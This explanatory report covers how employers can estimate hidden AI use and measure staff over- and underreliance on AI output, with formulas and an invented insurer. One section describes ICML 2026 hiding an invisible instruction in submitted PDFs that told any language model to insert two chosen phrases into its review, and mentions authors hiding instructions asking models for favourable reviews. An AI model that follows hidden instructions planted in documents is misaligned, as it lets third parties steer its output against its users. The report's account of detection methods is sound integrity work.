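Network logs can record visits to AI services in detail. Cloudflare's product, for example, routes staff web traffic through a gateway that matches each site against a catalogue of AI services and logs the user, device, location and volume of data. Its reports depend on TLS inspection, in which the gateway decrypts web traffic to read it, so an employer has to establish whether this is legal before turning it on. Even then, a visit to a chatbot doesn't prove that AI contributed to any particular piece of work, because the visit may have been for something else.

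AI features inside approved software are easy to overlook. A word processor or claims system may gain a writing assistant in a routine update, and the assistant's traffic can look the same in a network log as the rest of the program's. The false football match in the West Midlands Police report came from Copilot, which is made by Microsoft, whose software many offices already run. After each major update, somebody has to check which AI features are switched on and whether the supplier records their use.

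Adding another source helps only if it can detect use that the others miss. An employer could combine network logs, sign-in logs, device records and purchase records and still miss a claims handler who uses a free chatbot on her own phone. Any evidence would have to come from the work she hands in.

### Estimating AI use from text

Language models use some words and phrases more often than people do, which makes it possible to estimate how much of a large collection of text they wrote. Suppose the invented insurer's staff also write 10,000 file notes a month, and the rules say that they must write these without AI. A certain phrase appears in 1% of the notes that people write alone and 11% of those that AI writes. This month it appears in 3% of all notes, or 300. That is what the insurer would expect if AI had written 2,000 of them:

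2,000 AI notes × 11% + 8,000 human notes × 1% = 220 + 80 = 300 notes with the phrase

The estimate of 20% may be quite good for the department, but it is no basis for accusing anyone. Of the 300 notes that contain the phrase, people wrote 80 without help, so a manager who confronted the author of each one would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The manager would also miss the 1,780 AI-written notes that don't contain the phrase.

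Researchers reduce these errors, but do not remove them, by using many words at once or by training software to classify whole texts. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied a statistical method of this kind to 5.2 million papers. They warn that its results are probabilities for groups of papers, not judgements on single manuscripts.

The best commercial detectors do far better than checking for one phrase. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews of scientific papers. People wrote some of the reviews before ChatGPT existed, and language models wrote or polished the rest. Pangram and GPTZero, the two commercial detectors, detected 98.3% and 95.8% of the reviews written by a model. Pangram flagged none of the purely human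 reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. However, each misclassified about 3% of the AI-polished human reviews as AI-written, and many conferences allow polishing. Saha and colleagues calculate that even a 0.1% error rate would mean 75 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews.

Several flags against the same person are weaker evidence of AI use than they seem. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a style-based detector will repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a model's. Ten flagged notes by one claims handler may therefore all result from how she normally writes.

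An analyst can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human text and subtract those false flags from a group's total. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted to ten cancer research journals before ChatGPT was released, and it flagged 40 of them (0.22%). In 2024 it flagged 23%, far more than false flags at the earlier rate could explain. An employer could run the same test on its own letters from 2021. The resulting rate may be slightly too low for current writing, because people who read AI text all day may have started to write like it.

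### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

A marker placed in a document can reveal AI use without relying on writing style. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method in 2026 to enforce a ban on using AI to peer-review submitted papers.

ICML banned all use of AI in reviewing in 2025. Before setting the 2026 rules, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. Of the 74 who answered the final version of the survey, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred rules that allowed some AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers therefore adopted two policies. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors could require Policy A for their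 papers.

The organisers then checked whether reviewers kept to the ban, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit both phrases. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only commenting on it.

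The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. These reviewers had all chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy, and had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Among the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers that these 398 had submitted, about 2% of all submissions.

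The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at one in 10,000. The chance is so small because honest reviewers don't know which phrases the organisers drew and can include them only by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that every honest review happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. Those phrases make 28 of the dictionary's more than 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance that a review contains its paper's pair is about one in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews, the chance of even one false flag is then about one in 10,000. Unlike a text detector's error rate, this figure doesn't depend on whether some reviewers write like a language model.

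Several critics objected to the method itself, though few disputed its accuracy. When NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected to a trap that "presumes bad faith", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He had found hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there, and at first rejected the paper. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors do hide instructions that ask a model for a favourable review. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML called that misconduct but accepted hidden instructions meant to detect AI reviewing. A reviewer who finds hidden text may not know which kind it is.

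Sara Atito, an AI researcher, told The Transmitter that people blame reviewers too much for the problems of peer review. Another critic predicted that ICML's action would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and that they would then avoid policies that ban AI, according to *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, Briefly's summary of a Nature report. Nihar Shah, who oversaw scientific integrity at ICML and helped invent the method, said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

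Auer's complaint about bad faith is weaker at ICML, where reviewers could choose their policy and the method was public for almost all of the review period. His mistake about the authors is a more practical worry. An organisation that uses markers should tell people they exist, so that nobody blames a marked document's author. The penalty is harder to defend, because co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews also lost their papers.

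### Correcting a detected rate

A detected rate is wrong in two directions, because every method misses some AI use and may flag people who used none. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a method flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

detected share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

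Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (detected share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the invented insurer's logs flag 30 of its 200 claims staff (15%) for using unapproved AI tools. To test the logs, volunteers use such tools on work computers as staff might, and the logs detect 60% of them. The logs also wrongly flag 2% of people known not to have used any, perhaps because a web page loaded an AI service in the background. The corrected share is (0.15 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or about 22%, which is about 45 people. The logs flagged 27 of them and missed 18, and the other three flags were false. The correction covers only the situations that the volunteers tested. If they never used their own phones, the estimate still omits use on phones.

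At ICML there were practically no false flags, so the formula reduces to the number of flagged reviews divided by the sensitivity. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At 80% sensitivity, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 994 real cases (795 ÷ 0.8). If reviewers had also edited out half of the traces, which is purely an assumption, the sensitivity would fall to 40% and the estimate would rise to about 1,988.

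*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same conference, reports that reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. The check therefore flagged 1.5% of them, and the corrected figures amount to 1.9% and 3.8%.

Even 3.8% is far below the real rate of AI use. Kim and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey and put a sample of reviews through Pangram:

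| Method | Result under the complete ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews flagged, from about 5% of reviewers |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers said they had used a language model |
| Text detector | 47.8% of reviews classed as AI-written or mixed |

The hidden phrases catch people who give a model the paper and paste in its answer. They rarely catch someone who has a chatbot explain a proof or tidy up a paragraph, although Policy A banned that too. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B, which allowed both uses, reported using a model, but the check flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. The figures of 994 and 1,988 are therefore estimates of pasted reviews, not of all AI use.

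The twofold gap between the detector's figure and the survey's is harder to explain. The survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, and it over-represented those who had won awards for their reviewing. Some respondents may also not have admitted using AI, even anonymously. But Pangram may make more mistakes with reviews from 2026 than with the old ones Saha and colleagues used to test it. A cautious reading is that at least a fifth of the reviewers broke the ban, and perhaps about half did.

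The formula's result also depends on the detector's sensitivity, which varies with how people used AI. A detector in *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) flagged 35.5% of the reviews from ICML 2025, when the ban covered everyone. In tests it caught practically every review that a model had written from scratch, but only 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished. The true share of reviews that broke the ban was therefore about 35.5% if the rule-breakers had models write their reviews, but about 90% (35.5 ÷ 39.5) if they only had models polish them. An organiser can't determine from the detector alone which estimate is closer.

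Disclosed AI use provides another test of a detector's sensitivity. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors had disclosed AI use. Some of these authors may have used AI too lightly for the detector to register, but an employer would have the same problem with letters lightly edited by AI.

### Disclosed and detected use in journals

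Scientific journals are a good place to compare disclosed AI use with actual use, because many require disclosure and anyone can analyse the published text. He and Bu found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose its use. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in 76, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that the share of AI text was still about 40 times that.

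That ratio somewhat overstates concealment because it divides a share of text by a share of papers. The search also covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form. More authors disclose AI use when journals ask them directly. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 American medical journals, rising to 4.2% by May 2025.

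Even these rates are far below the 23% of abstracts that the detector flagged at the cancer journals in 2024. Those journals also required disclosure, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, according to Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in newspapers, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They checked 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, and in 96.5% of them the author had disclosed nothing. The team includes people from Pangram, which benefits if editors think they need a detector, but the team measured disclosure by reading the articles.

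Subtracting the disclosed share of AI use from the detected share does not measure hidden use, because the two shares can cover different work. Among the economics papers studied in *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), only about one in seven of those that disclosed AI use were flagged by a detector as AI-written, and only about one in eight of those flagged disclosed any use. The overlap was small because about four in five disclosures concerned coding, data work or analysis, which a text detector cannot pick up. Similarly, a claims handler might ask a chatbot whether a policy covers storm damage and then write the letter in her own words. A text detector would find nothing, even though AI had made the coverage decision. An employer has to match detections and disclosures case by case, and some use will appear in neither.

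### Estimates of unapproved use at work

Published figures on undisclosed AI use in ordinary workplaces come mostly from surveys, often by organisations with a commercial interest in the subject. In one of the largest, the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells advice on adopting and governing AI, surveyed 48,340 people. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and over half said they had concealed their use or passed off AI output as their own.

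Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops technology for AI agents, reported that employees at over 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies have bought an official subscription. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*, the report is based on interviews at 52 organisations, answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of some 300 public AI projects.

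The 90% is a share of companies, not workers. A firm of 10,000 people could count towards it because a few dozen of them use their own chatbots. Not all of that use is hidden or forbidden, since a company without a subscription may let staff use their own accounts. The Melbourne figure is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it covers every kind of rule-breaking, from pasting in customer data to using a banned tool once. The 22.5% at ICML is lower, perhaps because it covers one task over a few months, done by people who had accepted a clear ban. None of these figures can replace an employer's own measurement, but they make a result of zero hard to believe.

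### Following up

An employer's response to a detection should depend on how strong the evidence is. In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used text detectors only to choose which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should examine. It promised to act only if those reviewers found something concrete, such as a made-up reference or a false claim. Employers should be similarly cautious with network logs, which show that a person visited a chatbot but not what they did with the answer.

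Drafts can settle some doubtful cases. In newer instructions, ICLR asks reviewers who polish their text with AI to also submit the unpolished version, and treats a large mismatch in content as misrepresentation. An office could use a document's version history in the same way, which would at least let an honest employee show that the reasoning was hers.

An organisation often does not need to identify the people who hide their AI use. If the corrected figure for the invented insurer is 45 people out of 200, the official tool is probably failing at something, and the insurer can ask the whole department what that is. Punishing the 27 people found through the logs would miss the other 18 and would not fix the reason for the hidden use.

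An employer should also check the work itself, because hidden use may not have harmed it. Of the papers that could have had Policy B reviewers, ICML moved a random tenth to Policy A. It accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were almost identical. The stricter rule made no visible difference to acceptance rates, but many reviewers used AI under both policies, so the comparison can't show that AI is harmless in reviewing. At the insurer, a handler who secretly used a chatbot but checked every figure may have sent a better letter than a colleague who used the approved tool without checking its output.

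## Calculating overreliance, underreliance and calibration

To check the work itself, an employer needs some AI output it knows to be right or wrong, which it can get by examining a sample of finished work or by planting errors. It then has to decide what to calculate, because the same person's decisions can give an overreliance rate of 10% or 56%, depending on which cases are in the denominator. A team that lets few errors through may do so only because it rejects a lot of good work.

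### Two error rates, and why agreement hides them

Suppose the invented insurer compares two teams of claims staff. The figures below scale each team's results up to the insurer's full 10,000 drafts a month, 500 of which are wrong.

| Invented teams, per 10,000 drafts | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 9,025 | 7,600 |
| Right drafts rejected | 475 | 1,900 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 200 | 75 |
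| Wrong drafts rejected | 300 | 425 |

Team A accepts 200 of the 500 wrong drafts, so its overreliance rate is 40%. It rejects 475 of the 9,500 correct drafts, so its underreliance rate is 5%. Team B's overreliance rate is 15% and its underreliance rate is 20%.

A manager who looks only at how often staff agree with the AI will see 92% for team A and 77% for team B. The manager can learn little about errors from these figures, because 19 out of 20 drafts are right. Of the 1,550 extra drafts that team A accepts, 1,425 are right.

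Agreement also includes cases where people would have reached the same answer without the AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decisions varied widely. It was strongest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stick to their first opinion, which limited how much the AI could help.

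Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right about seven of them. One person follows nine of its recommendations and rejects one of the three wrong ones. Another follows only five, rejecting all three wrong ones and two right ones. Both make eight correct decisions, but the first accepts two thirds of the AI's errors and the second accepts none. An employer that scored only accuracy might send both on the same training course.

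At the insurer, approving every draft unread would even score higher on accuracy than either team. It would be the right decision for 95% of drafts, while team A is right on 93% and team B on 80%. The comparison is unfair to both teams because accuracy counts rejecting a good draft as being as bad as accepting a wrong one. A claims handler who rejects a good draft usually only loses some time writing her own.

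### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

Team B accepts fewer errors, but it also rejects more of everything, so it may be no better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory distinguishes between *discernment*, which is how well a person tells right output from wrong, and the *acceptance threshold*, which is how readily they accept output in general.

Imagine that each draft gives the handler an impression of how sound it is. Right drafts seem sounder than wrong ones on average, but some right drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The handler accepts every draft that seems sounder than a certain cut-off. Discernment, written d-prime, is the distance between the average impression of a right draft and that of a wrong one, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c and also called the criterion, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between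 those averages:

d-prime = z(share of right drafts accepted) − z(share of wrong drafts accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right drafts accepted) + z(share of wrong drafts accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Spreadsheets have it built in, usually as NORM.S.INV.

| Invented teams | z for right drafts | z for wrong drafts | d-prime | c |
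|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (accepts 95% and 40%) | 1.645 | −0.253 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Team B (accepts 80% and 15%) | 0.842 | −1.036 | 1.88 | 0.10 |

The teams tell right drafts from wrong ones almost equally well. Team A's negative threshold means it accepts drafts readily, while team B is close to neutral and slightly reluctant. If team A became as cautious as team B, it would get much the same results as team B, even if no one learned to spot new kinds of error.

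*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who report only accuracy and agreement miss such shifts in the threshold. One such shift occurred in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people who saw them followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference. Showing people the separate assessments had therefore lowered their threshold for following the advice without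 improving their discernment.

Published thresholds are comparable only if they use the same sign convention. In the formulas above, a "hit" is accepting a right draft. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, instead count catching an error as a hit in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). This leaves d-prime unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so team A's threshold would be +0.70. They also use a standard correction for small counts, which adds a half to the count and one to the total. A handler who accepts none of five wrong drafts then has a rate of 0.5 out of 6, or 8%, instead of 0%, for which z is minus infinity.

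### What each team costs

Whether the insurer should prefer team A or team B depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Replacing team A with team B would prevent 125 accepted errors a month and add 1,425 needless rejections, or 11.4 for each error prevented. Team B is therefore cheaper only if an accepted error costs more than 11.4 times as much as a needless rejection. Suppose that a needless rejection costs £5 in staff time:

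| Average cost of an accepted error (invented) | Team A, per month | Team B, per month | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £8,375 | £11,750 | £15,000 |
| £100 | £22,375 | £17,000 | £50,000 |

The average cost of an accepted error should allow for later checks, which catch some of these letters before they reach a claimant.

Peh and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold. Rearranged for accepting drafts, it sets how much likelier an impression must be to come from a right draft than from a wrong one before the handler should accept:

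required ratio = (wrong drafts ÷ right drafts) × (cost of accepting a wrong draft ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

best c = natural logarithm of the required ratio ÷ d-prime

If 500 drafts are wrong and 9,500 are right, and an accepted error costs £100 and a needless rejection £5, the ratio is 1.05 and the best threshold is about 0.03, close to team B's. Team A's threshold would be ideal if an accepted error cost about five times as much as a needless rejection, and team B's if it cost about 23 times as much. Peh and colleagues describe overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. A manager could correct team A's threshold by telling staff what a wrong letter costs.

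The best threshold also moves when the AI improves. If the share of wrong drafts falls from 5% to 2.5% and the costs stay at £100 and £5, the best threshold for a team with a d-prime of 1.89 drops to −0.35. A team that adjusts perfectly will then accept about 28% of wrong drafts instead of 17%, although the number of wrong drafts it accepts falls from 83 to 69. A higher overreliance rate after an upgrade does not prove that staff have become careless. But if the rate jumps from 40% to 80%, as in the earlier example of the insurer's better model, staff have relaxed far more than the improvement justifies.

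These calculations assume that impressions of right and wrong drafts follow normal distributions with equal spread. They also treat all errors as equally serious, so an insurer most worried about one kind of mistake should calculate the figures for that kind separately.

### What people would have done without the AI

An overreliance rate includes errors that people would have made on their own. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a recruitment website judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On items that the AI got wrong, the error rate without seeing an AI answer was 52% for tutors and 54% for the others. Seeing the AI's answer raised those rates to 66% and 76%, so the AI added only 14 and 22 percentage points.

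Researchers can separate these effects by recording a person's answer before they show the AI's. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

A claims handler estimates a repair at £2,000, the AI suggests £3,000, and she settles on £2,400. She has moved £400 of the £1,000 towards the AI's figure, so the weight on its advice is 0.4. This weight measures the AI's influence, not whether she was right to change her estimate. If the garage charges £3,000, she should have moved further, and if it charges £2,000, she shouldn't have moved at all. Raees and Papangelis invert this formula in the appendix to their review, which would give an infinite score to anyone who ignored the advice.

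Weight of advice is unreliable when the first answer is close to the AI's. If the handler had started at £2,990 and ended at £3,050, her weight would be 6. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting, therefore left out cases with a gap of less than five units and capped the weights between 0 and 1. The average weights were 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, weight of advice is the only common measure of reliance that extends to answers people can adopt in part.

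For answers that are simply right or wrong, two other measures cover the cases where the person and the AI start out disagreeing. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out both:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

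Suppose a handler at the invented insurer decides whether to pay each of 100 claims, sees the AI's recommendation, and then decides again:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Claims (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
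| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

Her relative AI reliance is 60% (12 out of 20) and her relative self-reliance is 70% (7 out of 10). She switched to the AI's answer in 15 of the 30 disagreements, a *switch fraction* of 50%. This measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also includes, doesn't show whether she switched in the right cases.

The same table gives several overreliance rates. The AI was wrong about 16 claims and the handler ended up agreeing with it on nine, a rate of 56%. But the AI changed her mind on only three of those nine, since she had already made the other six mistakes herself. Those three are 30% of the ten cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong. They are also 10% of the 30 disagreements, the denominator Raees and Papangelis use in their appendix. Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026), in *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*,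 rewrote the existing measures as probabilities to make such differences visible. Anyone who reports an overreliance rate should state its denominator.

People who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Treating these averages as acceptance rates of 34% and 20% gives a d-prime of roughly 0.43 and a threshold of 0.63, which means people were reluctant to follow the AI and poor at telling when they should. These values cover only disagreements, so they aren't comparable with those of teams A and B, which include every draft.

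The radiologists in the mammography experiment seemed far more willing to follow wrong advice, but they saw the suggestion together with the image. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that this step may anchor people to their first answer, and that many real jobs don't include it. Staff at the insurer see a finished draft before forming their own view, so such two-step experiments may underestimate how readily they accept it.

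### Calibration

To learn whether people know where the AI is weak, an employer has to compare their trust in it with its record on each kind of task, because overreliance rates don't show this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with one overall rating.

The simplest method is to ask staff how sure they are that each draft is right, then compare their average answer with the share of drafts that were right. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for testing trust calibration, subtracts the AI's estimated trustworthiness from the user's trust and sets a tolerance for the gap. A gap within the tolerance counts as calibrated, a larger positive gap as overtrust and a larger negative gap as undertrust. A tighter tolerance suits riskier work.

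| Kind of letter (invented) | Drafts | Actually right | Average confidence | Gap, in points | Share checked against the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 5,000 | 99% | 96% | −3 | 30% |
| Request for documents | 2,500 | 98% | 94% | −4 | 30% |
| Settlement offer | 1,500 | 92% | 94% | +2 | 35% |
| Refusal | 1,000 | 72% | 94% | +22 | 35% |

Across all 10,000 letters, average confidence is 95% and 95% of drafts are right, so staff appear perfectly calibrated. But splitting the letters by kind, with a tolerance of five points, shows that staff greatly overtrust the drafts that refuse a claim. An analyst can stop positive and negative gaps from cancelling out by averaging their absolute values, weighted by the number of drafts of each kind. This average, which researchers call the *expected calibration error*, is five points here.

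How often people check is a useful second measure, because they may say they distrust a system and then approve its work unread. A refusal is 28 times as likely to be wrong as an acknowledgement, but staff check refusals barely more often than acknowledgements. Their 3,125 checks a month cover only 170 of the 500 wrong drafts. Checking every refusal and settlement offer, and nothing else, would take 2,500 checks and cover 400 of the wrong drafts. Error rates alone should not decide where people check, though, because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a clumsy acknowledgement.

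Good calibration doesn't guarantee discernment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes this point about AI models, whose confidence can match their accuracy on average while being the same for right and wrong answers. People can have the same problem. A handler who is 72% confident in every refusal is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 280 of the 1,000 are wrong.

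### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about what good reliance on AI is. Raees and Papangelis found three views in the experiments they reviewed. Under the *traditional view*, used in ten studies, researchers compare the AI's answer with the person's final answer. Under the *appropriateness view*, used in another ten, they also include the person's first answer and consider only cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Under the *dominance view*, used in two, they consider all eight patterns in the handler's table and assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

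These views give the same behaviour different names:

| First answer → AI's answer → final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong → right → wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
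| Right → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" is an odd name for taking good advice, and it could easily mislead a reader who sees it in a summary.

Researchers also set different thresholds for appropriate reliance. One formula listed by Campagner and colleagues counts reliance as appropriate only if relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 100%, which hardly anyone will achieve. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a more attainable condition, that the person with AI must do better than either the person or the AI alone. The hypothetical handler was right about 74 claims at first and 83 after seeing the AI's answers. The AI alone was right about 84, so she would have needed 85 to meet this condition.

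Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a different standard. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same information as the person and knows how likely each side is to be right, but has no hindsight. Suppose the handler's 30 disagreements with the AI fall into two kinds:

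| Kind of claim (invented) | Disagreements | AI right | Handler right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Water damage | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on motor claims and the handler's first answer on water damage. That would settle 24 of the 30 disagreements correctly. Adding the 64 claims on which both were right from the start gives 88 correct decisions. The ideal reliance level is 67% (20 of the 30 disagreements) and the handler's is 50%, so by this standard she relies on the AI too little.

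The ordinary error rates suggest instead that she relies on the AI too much. She accepts 56% of its wrong answers and rejects only 10% of its right ones, so a manager would probably tell her to be more sceptical. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice.

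Guo and colleagues also split the shortfall by cause. The handler falls five claims short of the ideal (88 − 83). If she had still followed the AI in 15 disagreements, but only on motor claims, she would have been right about 84.5 claims on average. Of the five claims, 3.5 (88 − 84.5) are therefore due to following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and 1.5 (84.5 − 83) to following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is four claims here. Telling people how accurate the AI is may reduce reliance loss if they have underestimated it. To reduce discrimination loss, people need help judging individual cases, such as a clearer display or a step that makes them think before accepting.

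This standard is the most complete of those described here and the hardest to apply. It requires first answers and enough disagreements of each kind to estimate who is usually right. Ten water-damage claims could illustrate the standard but would be too few for that estimate.

### When the AI is better than its user

If the invented handler couldn't tell which claims the AI was bad at, her best policy would be to follow it every time. She would then get 84 claims right instead of 83, and her overreliance rate would be 100%.

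The experiment by Chen and colleagues produced this pattern with real people. The researchers chose items on which the AI was right 80% of the time, so participants could have scored 80% by copying it. The highest scorers were people from the recruitment website who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation and highlighted text. They were right 77% of the time but were also wrong on 84% of the items the AI got wrong, the highest rate of any group. Trained tutors who saw only the AI's answer had an overreliance rate of 66% but scored 70%. Experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right.

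In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. People made the correct final decision in about 17 or 18 of these 34, fewer than if they had always followed the AI. Results varied widely between datasets, however. In a task on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only slightly more than half the time, so they would have done better by following it more often. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they could improve much only by getting better at telling when the AI was wrong.

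It is also harder for human checks to improve on a more accurate AI. Schoeffer and colleagues' definitions imply that overriding an AI on yes-or-no decisions raises accuracy only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who catches every error must still reject fewer than one in 19 of its right answers to raise accuracy. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is one in 99.

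The insurer's letters are different because a handler who rejects a good draft can still send a good letter, though she may also make mistakes. Team A rejects 775 drafts a month and team B rejects 2,325, and staff must rewrite them all. If 10% of the rewritten letters are wrong, team A sends about 278 bad letters (200 approved drafts and 78 rewrites) and team B about 308 (75 approved drafts and 233 rewrites). Team B, the more cautious team, sends more bad letters than team A once staff get more than about 8% of their rewrites wrong. At the 10% error rate, both teams still do better than if they approved every draft, which would let through 500 bad letters.

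An employer therefore needs to know how often staff are wrong without AI before it tells them to reject more of the AI's answers. If the AI does better than staff on every kind of case they can recognise, and their corrections do more harm than good, it is reasonable for them to defer to the AI even though some errors will pass. But the employer then can't count staff approval as a safety control, and has to accept the remaining errors or find another way to catch them.

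### Which measure answers which question

Most employers will need only a few of these measures. Those in the first four rows below don't require staff to record an answer before they see the AI's.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much wrong output do staff let through, and how much good output do they reject? | Overreliance and underreliance rates | Outputs known to be right or wrong, and what staff did with them |
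| Do staff fail to spot errors, or do they accept too readily? | d-prime and c | Both acceptance rates, with enough wrong outputs to estimate them |
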